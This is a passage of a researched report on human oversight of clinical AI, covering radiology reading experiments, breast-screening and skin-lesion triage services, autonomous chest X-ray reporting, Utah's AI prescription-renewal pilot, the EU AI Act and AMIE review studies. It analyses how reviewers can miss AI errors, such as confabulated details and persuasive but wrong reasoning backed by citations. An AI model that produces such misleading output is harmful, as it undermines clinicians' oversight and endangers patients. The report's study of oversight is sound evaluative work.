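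The pattern is also not universal. Khosravi and Huo cite a programming benchmark designed for collaboration, on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%.

Their paper also shows that reading times can be misleading. In one sample of the X-ray data, a read took 117 seconds with the AI and 176 without it. The size of the sample suggests that it comes from the part of the experiment in which radiologists always read each case without the AI first, so they were probably faster the second time because they already knew the image.

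### When physicians prefer a wrong answer

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but physicians can also be too easily persuaded. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged AI answers to 315 cases, mostly from examinations and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search and image analysis, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The researchers call the first version agentic because it chose which tools to use, though it only gave advice.

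For each case, the physicians ranked the three answers by how willing they were to adopt them. The version with tools was right in only 110 cases and wrong in 205. The researchers count ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance, which physicians did in 49 of the 205 cases (23.9%). They count ranking a right answer second or third as aversion, which physicians did in five of the 110 cases, a rate the researchers put at 4.6%. For the version without tools, over-reliance was 27.4% and aversion was 52.9%.

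These figures measure preference, and they probably exaggerate both over-reliance and distrust. Physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so a physician could be counted as over-relying on an answer she would never have used. A correct answer also counted as distrusted if she preferred another correct answer. This may explain much of the 52.9%, since the version without tools was ranked against a version of the same system with tools.

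The judgments of the reasoning are more worrying. Physicians also compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3, and preferred that of the version with tools in 265 cases. Since that version was right in only 110 cases, they must have preferred its reasoning in at least 155 where its answer was wrong. They often liked it because it cited medical literature. Citations could similarly reassure a doctor who supervises an agent by reading its reasons, even when its answer is wrong. The doctor might also run out of time, as the physicians' most common complaint was about reasoning that went in circles and took long to read.

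### The case for separate roles

In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiologist experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that if people are bad at combining their own judgement with an AI's, it is better to give people and AI separate jobs. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the journal.

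The editorial describes three arrangements. The AI can go first, for instance by collecting the relevant parts of the patient's record before the radiologist reads the image. The radiologist can go first and leave the report and follow-up recommendations to the AI. Or the hospital can allocate cases, with the AI deciding some alone, radiologists deciding others, and both working on the rest. For example, an AI might clear normal images and send only the abnormal ones to radiologists. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers case allocation the most promising.

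Only case allocation divides patients between the radiologist and the AI. In the other two arrangements the radiologist still reads every image, so they save less of her time but avoid the hardest question about oversight. They may suit a hospital that wants clearer roles and is not ready to let an AI decide alone.

The article *Beyond autonomy* takes the opposite side, arguing for AI teammates instead of AI doctors. Part of its evidence is that experts gave up correct judgments when an AI disagreed with them, but that is at least as much a problem for AI teammates as for an AI with its own caseload. A system that gathers material for meetings about cancer patients supports the article's case better, since it reportedly cut preparation from hours to minutes. That system does work the doctors would otherwise have done, much like the AI-first arrangement.

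A stronger objection to case allocation is that it can leave out the patient's history. An opacity on an X-ray may be pneumonia, or it may be cancer, particularly if the patient has no cough. An AI that receives only the image cannot use that information, and neither can a rule that allocates cases by the AI's confidence. The delegation calculation also appears to pool readings with and without history, so it probably slightly understates what radiologists can do in practice. Hospitals could reduce the problem by giving the history to the AI or to the allocation rule, but they would then need to test the new version, because the published results are for an AI without the history.

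Rare findings are another difficulty, because an AI cannot flag a condition it was never trained to recognise. CheXpert covers 14 kinds of finding, and the main results of the radiologist experiment cover two broad ones. An AI might correctly rule out pneumonia and clear the image, leaving nobody to notice a small tumour. A radiologist can miss the tumour too, but she has a chance of seeing it even when she was asked only about pneumonia. The AI in the experiment also compared better with radiologists on some findings than on others. It beat 69% of them on airspace opacity but only 43% on pneumothorax, air around the lung that can cause it to collapse. These comparisons are rough because they include few patients with the condition.

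Critics also worry about lost skill. OrbitCME's *The AI Will Not See You Now*, a company blog post, argues much as Bainbridge did in 1983 that supervising is no substitute for practice. This concern applies more to a radiologist who mainly monitors AI than to one with a full caseload of her own. Dividing cases between radiologists and AI could still harm trainees, who need to see many normal images before they can recognise an abnormal one. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a hospital could have AI read overnight X-rays first and switch to the doctor-first arrangement when teaching residents.

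Liability may be harder to resolve. A radiologist signs every report when AI only gives advice, but nobody reads the images that an AI clears alone, so it may be unclear who is responsible if one of those patients turns out to have cancer. Rajpurkar and Topol acknowledge that liability concerns have slowed the adoption of AI, and propose that independent bodies certify systems for clinical use. Certification could show that a system was fit for clinical use, but someone would still have to take responsibility for a missed cancer.

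### What a reading experiment leaves out

No radiologist in these studies worked with a divided caseload. The researchers used readings of unsorted cases to calculate how a division would perform, which assumes that people would read a sorted pile in the same way. Suppose 15 of 100 patients have a condition, and the AI takes 49 patients, only one of whom has it. The radiologist then reads the other 51, of whom 14 have the condition, so the rate of disease in her pile is about 27% instead of 15%. She may start to expect disease and raise more false alarms, or stay alert because the work is no longer monotonous. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a division could change what radiologists expect, and leave the question to later research.

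The experiment also had no queue or time limit, and a patient's condition did not change while the participants thought. The calculation values each minute of a radiologist's time at about $3.60, however many patients are waiting, so handing cases to the AI could be worth more in a busy department than the experiment implies. But the remaining cases would be mostly the uncertain ones, and a radiologist who reads nothing else for eight hours may tire sooner. The researchers repeated the calculation with reading times that varied with the AI's prediction and got similar results, but those times came from people reading a mixture of cases.

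The experiment also leaves out interruptions. It recorded active time on the reading screen, but a hospital radiologist also answers calls from the ward and breaks off for emergencies. Advice might be more useful to a radiologist who has just lost her place, since a prediction could direct her back to the suspicious part of the image. It might also tempt her to accept the AI's answer and move on. The published averages can't show which happens more often.

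Finally, the participants knew that the patients were past cases and that their answers would not affect anyone's care. This does not seem to have made them careless, because they agreed with the panel about as often as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Fear of blame could still change how radiologists respond to an AI's advice. The researchers considered whether radiologists might be reluctant to rule out a condition for fear of being sued, and rejected this because participants lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. Radiologists might be less willing to do that in a hospital, where a patient could sue over a missed diagnosis.

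## Trials and deployed services in which AI takes a share of real patients

Some health services already let an AI system decide some cases alone, and researchers have tested similar arrangements in trials and on stored records. The largest studies are in breast screening, where researchers can check for mistakes because a cancer missed at screening is usually found within a few years.

### Mammograms that only the AI reads

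In the Netherlands, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2025), in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, simulated a hybrid in which an AI system decides alone when it is certain and two radiologists read the rest. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach with Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, they used 41,469 stored examinations of 15,522 women screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. These included 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

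The AI system estimates how likely it is that a suspicious region is malignant. The researchers took the average estimate p for the most suspicious region and measured uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0% or 100%, and peaks at 1 when p is 50%. An estimate of 2% has an entropy of 0.14 and an estimate of 30% has 0.88. If the entropy is low, the AI recalls the woman for further tests when p is above the recall threshold and gives her a normal result when p is below it. Everyone else goes to the two radiologists. The researchers used part of the data to set the thresholds.

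*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that, with hybrid reading, radiologists would have had to read 61.9% of the examinations, leaving about 38% to the AI. Recall and cancer detection rates stayed close to those of double reading. The only cancer found at screening that hybrid reading would have missed, shown in *Healthcare in Europe*, was in a 52-year-old woman whom the programme had recalled after arbitration between her readers.

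Like any confidence threshold, this one does not catch confident mistakes. If the system gives a malignant tumour a 1% chance of being malignant, the entropy is 0.08 and the woman goes home.

A simulation on old records also can't show what would have happened to women whom only the AI would have recalled. They had no biopsy at the time, so unless a cancer appeared later, nobody can tell whether the AI raised a false alarm or found a cancer early. The simulation also doesn't show how much time radiologists would save. Suppose the 38 examinations in every hundred that go to the AI would have taken 40 seconds each, while the other 62 take 70 seconds each. The AI then removes 38% of the examinations but only 26% of the reading time. Verboom told RSNA that this needs further research, ideally a prospective trial. She said "We're not there yet", but expects that some women will eventually get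 a result without any radiologist looking.

In such a service, no radiologist could overrule the AI's decision on those women. The main check would be to count interval cancers afterwards, and the screening programme would have to pay for that.

### A trial in which radiologists still read every mammogram

The Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled women attending screening, used AI more cautiously, with at least one radiologist reading every examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes that the system also helped the radiologists with detection.

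ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. In the latest publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. They concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

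News reports turned this into a stronger claim, a 12% cut in interval cancers. The rates correspond to roughly 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

The evidence of improvement is stronger for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. By rough arithmetic, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. This difference is far larger than the difference in interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening round. Finding them early may help some women, but others may have had slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed them.

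MASAI reduced the number of readings while keeping a radiologist on every case. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 women, and the Dutch hybrid would need about 124. MASAI needed about 112 because most women had only one reader. The two programmes differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, and a service that combined both ideas could save more than either. Still, a country with double reading can apparently save a lot of radiologists' time before it has to let AI decide alone, but countries with single reading do not have this option.

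Monitoring in MASAI meant following the women for two years to count their cancers. Swedish cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the government paid for the research. A screening programme that adopted the method would need to pay for continued monitoring from its own budget.

### Skin lesions discharged by AI

In England's National Health Service (NHS), an AI system called DERM discharges some patients whom no specialist has seen. A family doctor refers someone with a suspicious skin lesion, and staff photograph it with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then divides patients according to its own diagnosis. If it classifies the lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with advice to watch for changes. If it suspects cancer or a precursor of cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the images and decides what to do.

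NICE, which advises the NHS on new technologies, conditionally approved DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Hospitals may use DERM for three years while they and its maker, Skin Analytics, collect more evidence. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

According to the company's NHS records from 2020 to 2023, DERM detected 97% of skin cancers and 95% of melanomas. The records cover 85,955 lesions, but only the 27,747 that were assessed with a recent version of the software and had final outcomes could be used to calculate these figures. In one study, DERM found 94.0% of cancers, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists who worked from images. In another, it found 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient. NICE's committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive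 than dermatologists, but neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. In the smaller study, DERM's true sensitivity could plausibly have been between 85% and 98%.

Hospitals can add a second read, in which a clinician checks the lesions that DERM marks for discharge. The group that assessed the evidence for NICE estimated that the second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. At two NHS trusts, though, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges.

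The table is a rough calculation of what this means for 10,000 lesions. It assumes that 6% are cancers, the rate among urgent referrals in general, and that DERM alone correctly discharges 42% of the rest, the figure in the company's economic model. It also assumes that second readers overturn 45% of discharges.

| | DERM alone | DERM with second read |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions discharged | 3,978 | 2,188 |
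| Lesions passed to a dermatologist | 6,022 | 7,812 |
| Second reads | 0 | 3,978 |
| Cancers missed | 30 | 12 |

The second read finds 18 more cancers, but it also returns nearly 1,800 people without cancer to the dermatologist. The company charges £17 for its own dermatologist to do each second read. At that price, the second reads would cost about £68,000, or nearly £3,800 for each extra cancer found, excluding the additional dermatology work. These inputs come from different sites, so the results are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

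Very few of the overturned discharges can have been missed cancers, since cancers make up less than 1% of DERM's discharges in this calculation. Second readers may be cautious because a missed melanoma can kill. They may also recognise harmless conditions that need treatment, since DERM can name only six types of benign lesion. The time model used an invented figure of one in ten for how often a reviewing doctor overrules the agent. If the real figure is closer to one in two, much of the time spent on oversight comes after the check.

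NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to begin with a second read and move to autonomous use once they have "local confidence in implementation practices". It gives no numerical test for that confidence, and local experience would be a poor guide to missed cancers. A clinic that has seen 60 cancers should expect about two misses if DERM's sensitivity is 97% and three if it is 95%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The clinic might still notice an obvious problem, such as staff taking blurred photographs.

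For patients with black or brown skin, NHS England wants the second read to continue for the full three years. The company's data showed no missed cancers in these patients but included few such patients, and the two main studies included almost nobody with black skin.

When DERM works autonomously and wrongly discharges a patient, the patient is usually the first person who can get the decision reversed, by noticing that the lesion is changing and going back to the family doctor. Some patients will do this late. Hospitals and the company monitor accuracy and the use of dermatologists' time. An independent group at NHS England is to advise on what they measure, and NICE expects the company to confirm each year that the evidence is being collected.

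The NHS pays £30 per referral for DERM, plus £8.20 if its own staff review the case remotely. The company takes £2.30 off the combined price, reducing it to £35.90, for hospitals that share their biopsy results, which provide data on how well DERM performs. But doctors biopsy lesions they find suspicious, so a lesion that DERM has wrongly discharged won't have a biopsy result unless the patient comes back. The data therefore reveals false alarms much more readily than missed cancers.

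### Chest X-rays reported as normal

Chest X-rays are a natural candidate for autonomous reporting because many show nothing wrong. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), a preprint, examines software that sorts X-rays requested by family doctors. The software marked 20.0% of them as normal with high confidence, and the hospitals received the result after an average of 7.1 seconds. It was wrong about 36 X-rays, or 0.77%. Radiologists who audited these errors considered none of the abnormalities clinically significant.

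The figure of 0.77% is a share of all the X-rays, including the four fifths that the software did not clear. The preprint also gives a negative predictive value of 0.96, which means that about 4% of the X-rays that the software cleared had an abnormality it missed. Whether that is acceptable depends almost entirely on whether the auditors were right that these abnormalities did not matter.

A Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* by Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), used a stricter setting on 1,529 hospital patients. The AI recognised 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays and 616 of the 617 with critical findings. It could have cleared only 28.0% of the normal X-rays. These made up just 7.8% of all the X-rays, because most of the patients had abnormal ones. Ten of the 130 X-rays it would have cleared were abnormal.

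The radiologists' original reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays. Comparing this figure with the AI's probably overstates the AI's advantage, because a radiologist may leave an old scar out of a report if it makes no difference to the patient. Radiologists have less reason to omit critical findings, but their reports still identified only 93.5% of the X-rays that had them, compared with 99.8% for the AI. This gap is a serious reason not to treat a radiologist's reading as the safe default.

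In 2024, Plesner's group estimated that AI could report more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than radiologists make. Plesner told RSNA that hospitals should not adopt this widely before a prospective test. After the 2023 study, the researchers had suggested to RSNA a test in which radiologists still review the X-rays that the AI has reported. This would be a good way to find the AI's mistakes, but it would save no reading time during the test.

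Once radiologists stop reviewing the software's normal reports, the family doctor who requested the X-ray is best placed to question one, but she has reason to do so only if it doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. Radiologists can audit a sample afterwards, but unless the software's supplier pays for their time, the audit takes up time in the same departments whose workload the software is supposed to reduce.

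### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, physicians will withdraw from reviewing the AI's decisions according to a plan set in advance. The AI, from the company Doctronic, asks patients about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It can then renew a prescription for a chronic condition for up to 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, and it passes complicated cases to a physician.

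The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of oversight for AI prescription renewals. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, clinicians review only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company checks 10% of cases, but the state's letter is more authoritative.

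Utah has tightened the condition for leaving the first phase. The original agreement required 250 renewals in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 of its own, as well as the office's approval. This is an improvement, because the state could learn little about the safety of renewing antidepressants from 250 safe renewals of blood pressure tablets.

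TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information first in the other 9%. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

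For 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because a second physician saw a case only if the first had not agreed, so a second opinion could raise the AI's score but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician. In *Healthcare AI*, the state told its medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, disagreement among doctors could explain much of the 9%.

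Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind these figures. They knew what the AI had recommended and worked from information it had collected, so they could not easily notice a question it had failed to ask. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

Nobody yet knows what happens when sampling replaces full review. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. After about three months of operation, the state wrote in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. The agreement runs until October 2026 unless the state extends it.

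In the first phase, a physician can stop a renewal before it takes effect. In the second, the physician can reverse it, but the patient may already have taken the drug. In the third, the pharmacist is the only professional who routinely handles every renewal before the patient gets the drug. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a company physician, and patients can also ask for a company physician.

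Doctronic pays for most of the oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring and for monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI, while the state audits the main figures. This saves the public some money. But Doctronic charges patients a fee for each renewal, and physicians' time reduces its earnings, so it has a financial interest in reaching the third phase.

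### What an audit by sampling can catch

If physicians review the required 250 renewals in a medication group and find no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 250 cases. The test can therefore rule out a rate of 1 in 50 but not 1 in 100, which would mean 100 serious mistakes a year at 10,000 renewals a year.

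Random sampling after the review ends can narrow this down. The chance that a sample of n cases includes at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of cases with a mistake. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of them, five patients a month are affected. A physician who checks one renewal in ten has a 39% chance of seeing any of these mistakes in a given month, and a 95% chance over six months. By then about 30 patients have had the wrong renewal, and the sample has included about three of them.

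A sample therefore measures how well the agent performs but protects few of the patients whose cases it might have got wrong.

The results of a review are also valid only for the system that the physicians reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, since physicians had found many escalations too cautious. That may well be right, but the tuned system would newly approve cases that the earlier version had escalated, and these would not be among the renewals that physicians had already checked. A regulator could ask for another 250 full reviews after each substantial change, limited to the kinds of case that the change affects.

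### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

European law has a general rule on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
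- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Another article of the Act obliges the hospital to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act does not require a clinician to approve each medical decision, so it does not forbid autonomous discharges or reports. It also sets no minimum for the share of cases checked or the time spent checking them. A hospital could give a well-trained dermatologist a stop button and full authority to reverse discharges, but only ten minutes a week to review them. That would be hard to call effective oversight, but the Act leaves regulators and courts to decide what counts as effective.

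The rule covers AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, if device law requires an independent body to assess them. It was due to apply to them from August 2027, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed this to 2 August 2028. Until then, European hospitals that assign AI its own patients must take their standards of oversight from device law, professional rules and their own policies. The Act does not govern hospitals in England or the pilot in Utah, though a British or American company would have to comply to sell its system in the EU.

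### Clinicians' objections and the shortage of staff

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. They argued that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, adjusting doses and looking for side effects. The American College of Physicians added that a refill request may be when a doctor discovers that a patient's condition is getting worse, and objected to any renewal without a physician's review at the time.

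The state declined to suspend the pilot because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it did not address the objection to later phases. The AI's escalation rules are a better answer, provided its questions reveal any worsening that a doctor would have noticed. The physicians who objected also assume that a refill request normally leads to a proper reassessment, but a doctor who approves twenty refills between appointments may ask fewer questions than the AI does.

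Dermatologists raised a similar point with NICE. In a face-to-face appointment, they can examine the whole body and find lesions that nobody has photographed, but they acknowledged that the NHS did not have the capacity to do this. Patients' representatives on the committee preferred to see a dermatologist in person and worried about AI being used without any professional review.

The usual reply is that there are too few specialists. According to a 2021 report, English dermatology had 659 consultants and 159 full-time vacancies, and at least ten NHS trusts had no consultant dermatologist. In 2023/24, about 120,000 people on the urgent skin cancer pathway waited more than 28 days for an answer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the MASAI researchers also cite staff shortages as a reason to adopt AI. If patients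 would otherwise wait months, an AI's decision now should be compared with a specialist's decision much later, when a cancer may have grown.

A shortage is a good reason to let AI take some of the work, but it is a weaker reason to stop checking what the AI does. NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of the roughly 650,000 people referred each year, or 195,000. Suppose a second read takes two minutes, readers overturn 45% of the discharges, and each of those costs a dermatologist another ten minutes. The total is about 21,000 hours a year, the work of some 13 full-time dermatologists, or 2% of the 659. Two thirds of that time goes on the overturned discharges. (The minutes are invented, and patients who then need an appointment in person would take longer.)

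It is also uncertain how much time autonomous use would free up. DERM removes people from the urgent pathway, but some of them have psoriasis or another condition that still needs a dermatologist, and they may join the routine queue instead. NICE has asked hospitals to measure the effect on both queues, with and without the second read.

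## Studies of clinicians who review an AI system's consultations

The time model and the estimate of what second reads would cost the NHS both used invented review times. Researchers have begun to measure how long reviews take, and whether they improve decisions, in studies of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a Google system that interviews patients by text chat. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, had physicians review AMIE's consultations afterwards. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had physicians watch the consultations live.

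### Approving a consultation afterwards

Vedadi and colleagues tested a version called g-AMIE (the g is for "guardrailed"), which interviews the patient but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician. Such advice means a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, a test or a referral. One part of the system conducts the interview, and another checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with the patient's account, any measurements, a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient about the diagnosis and next steps.

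A physician then reviews the transcript, the note and the draft message on a screen. She can edit the note and the message, and she either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no advice until she decides, so this is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. It is close to the advice design, except that the agent also does the interview, and any time saved comes from the interview. The patient need not be present for the review, so one physician could work through a queue of finished interviews.

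In the test, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. They presented each case three times: to g-AMIE, to one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and to one of a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write the note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews, and 19 others rated the results.

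| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating of the whole consultation after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An automated rater built on the same Gemini model as g-AMIE scored the diagnoses against the known answers, but the physicians who rated them also ranked g-AMIE first. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the physicians g-AMIE was compared with normally explain their thinking as they go along and had no training in interviewing by text while withholding their conclusions. The results show that g-AMIE suits this arrangement better than they do, but not that it is better at their job. Alphabet, Google's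 parent company, funded the study.

### How long the review took

Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took about 60% as long as a full text consultation. But the consultation time comes from an earlier study of AMIE with different physicians and procedures, which could account for part of the gap.

Typing is a bigger problem. Brodeur and colleagues note that the earlier tests confined physicians to text, which is not how they usually work. Suppose a typed consultation takes 20 minutes and reviewing the AI's takes 12. The review saves the physician time only if the same conversation aloud would have taken her more than 12 minutes. If it would have taken ten, she loses time.

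The 40% time saving also leaves out the patients the clinician still has to see. Reviewers did not approve g-AMIE's message in four of the 60 cases, and those patients would need a consultation on top of the review. Including those consultations raises the average time per patient from 60% of a consultation to about 67%, so the saving is closer to a third.

The gain would be even smaller in a divided caseload. The doctor in the time model needed four minutes to decide a case and gave half her patients to the agent. If reviewing a case, including any corrections, took 60% as long, or 2.4 minutes, her average time per patient would fall by 14%, from four minutes to 3.45.

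The comparison within the study is sounder, because the same physicians used the same screen for every case. They took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human interviewers' cases. So the time saving, if real, comes from someone else having done the interview, not from the AI system's work being quick to check. A clinic could get the same saving by having a nurse practitioner do the interview, but it would have to pay for it.

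### Why long notes were tiring

g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians', and Vedadi and colleagues suspect that this explains both the extra time and a heavier mental load. The system can easily write extra text, but the physician who signs the note has to read it and, if she is careful, compare it with the transcript.

The researchers interviewed seven of the reviewing physicians, who had first filled in a modified NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The questionnaire covered reading the transcript, editing the documents and deciding what should happen next. The physicians found the editing mentally demanding, often because they were writing for several readers at once, including the patient, other clinicians and the people who handle billing. They also complained that g-AMIE often wrote the patient's history as one large paragraph, and asked for bullet points instead.

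Many of the physicians' edits only shortened the notes. In a typical one, the physician spent time deleting g-AMIE's justification for its list of diagnoses, which should help a reviewer judge whether the list is right. The health professionals in the Dutch triage simulation had left similar explanations unread.

The length of the notes may have had some value, though, since a longer note can reflect a more thorough interview. Independent raters found g-AMIE's notes more readable, complete and accurate than the clinicians', and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each case, more than either human group. The researchers did not vary the length of the notes while keeping the content the same, so their explanation for the load remains a hypothesis. The seven physicians also rated their effort from memory after the study, and rated only the reviewing, so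 their answers can't show whether reviewing was more tiring than seeing patients.

### Whether the edits improved the decisions

Reviewing did not reliably improve g-AMIE's diagnoses. The independent raters judged that the physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and worsened it in 13. Edits improved the early-career physicians' lists in 12 of 60 cases and the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' lists in ten.

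Part of this would be expected even if the edits were no better than chance, because most changes to a very good list make it worse, while a poor list is easy to improve. Vedadi and colleagues mention this possibility, known as regression towards the mean. Still, a clinic that wanted only the best list of diagnoses would have done better to use g-AMIE's list unedited.

The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations. Physicians also often added that a patient might need more urgent care, which a score for diagnoses does not measure. The reviewers had no training in the task and only two options at the end of a review. In interviews, they said they would have liked to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance.

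But the raters thought the physician had made the right decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43.3%, they judged that she had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% that she had too little information to send one. These are one group of physicians' opinions of another's decisions, and the two groups may have had different settings in mind, since nobody had specified what tests or services were available. Even so, the physicians approved 93.3% of messages while their colleagues found fault with about half of the decisions, so a physician's signature offers less protection than it suggests.

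### Whether reviewers catch errors

Some of g-AMIE's mistakes were confabulations, which are invented or misremembered details. The researchers put the confabulation rate at 12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the early-career physicians and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one case g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then used its supposed absence to argue that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician who read only the note would find this argument sound. To catch the mistake, she would have to notice the pain in the transcript.

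Vedadi and colleagues write that the reviewers consistently corrected confabulations. This is encouraging, but it is based on a qualitative reading of the edits and does not give a detection rate. Nobody had planted errors in the notes, so there was no fixed list of mistakes to compare the corrections with.

Planted errors, which Reid and colleagues recommend as a routine check on reviewers, would supply that list, but a useful estimate of a reviewer's detection rate requires many of them. If a physician finds seven of ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If she finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. A clinic could reach a useful estimate sooner by pooling several physicians' results, but it would then learn little about any one of them. It would also need a reliable way to remove any planted errors the physicians missed before it sent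 the messages.

### Watching live in a clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments completed a chat with it up to five days beforehand, and 98 of them attended the appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients directly about possible diagnoses, which it framed as topics to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live, because a review afterwards would have been too late to stop a harmful remark.

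Seven internal medicine physicians shared the job of supervising the chats. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen, and the supervisor watched with her camera off. She was to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the chat seriously distressed the patient, she saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterward, she corrected any errors and answered questions.

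The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats, but they made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that the date of a past operation was in the future.

Zero stops in 100 chats is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 300 stops a year in a service with 10,000 chats a year. The rate could also be higher among patients the study excluded, such as pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. Participants knew a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system's limits.

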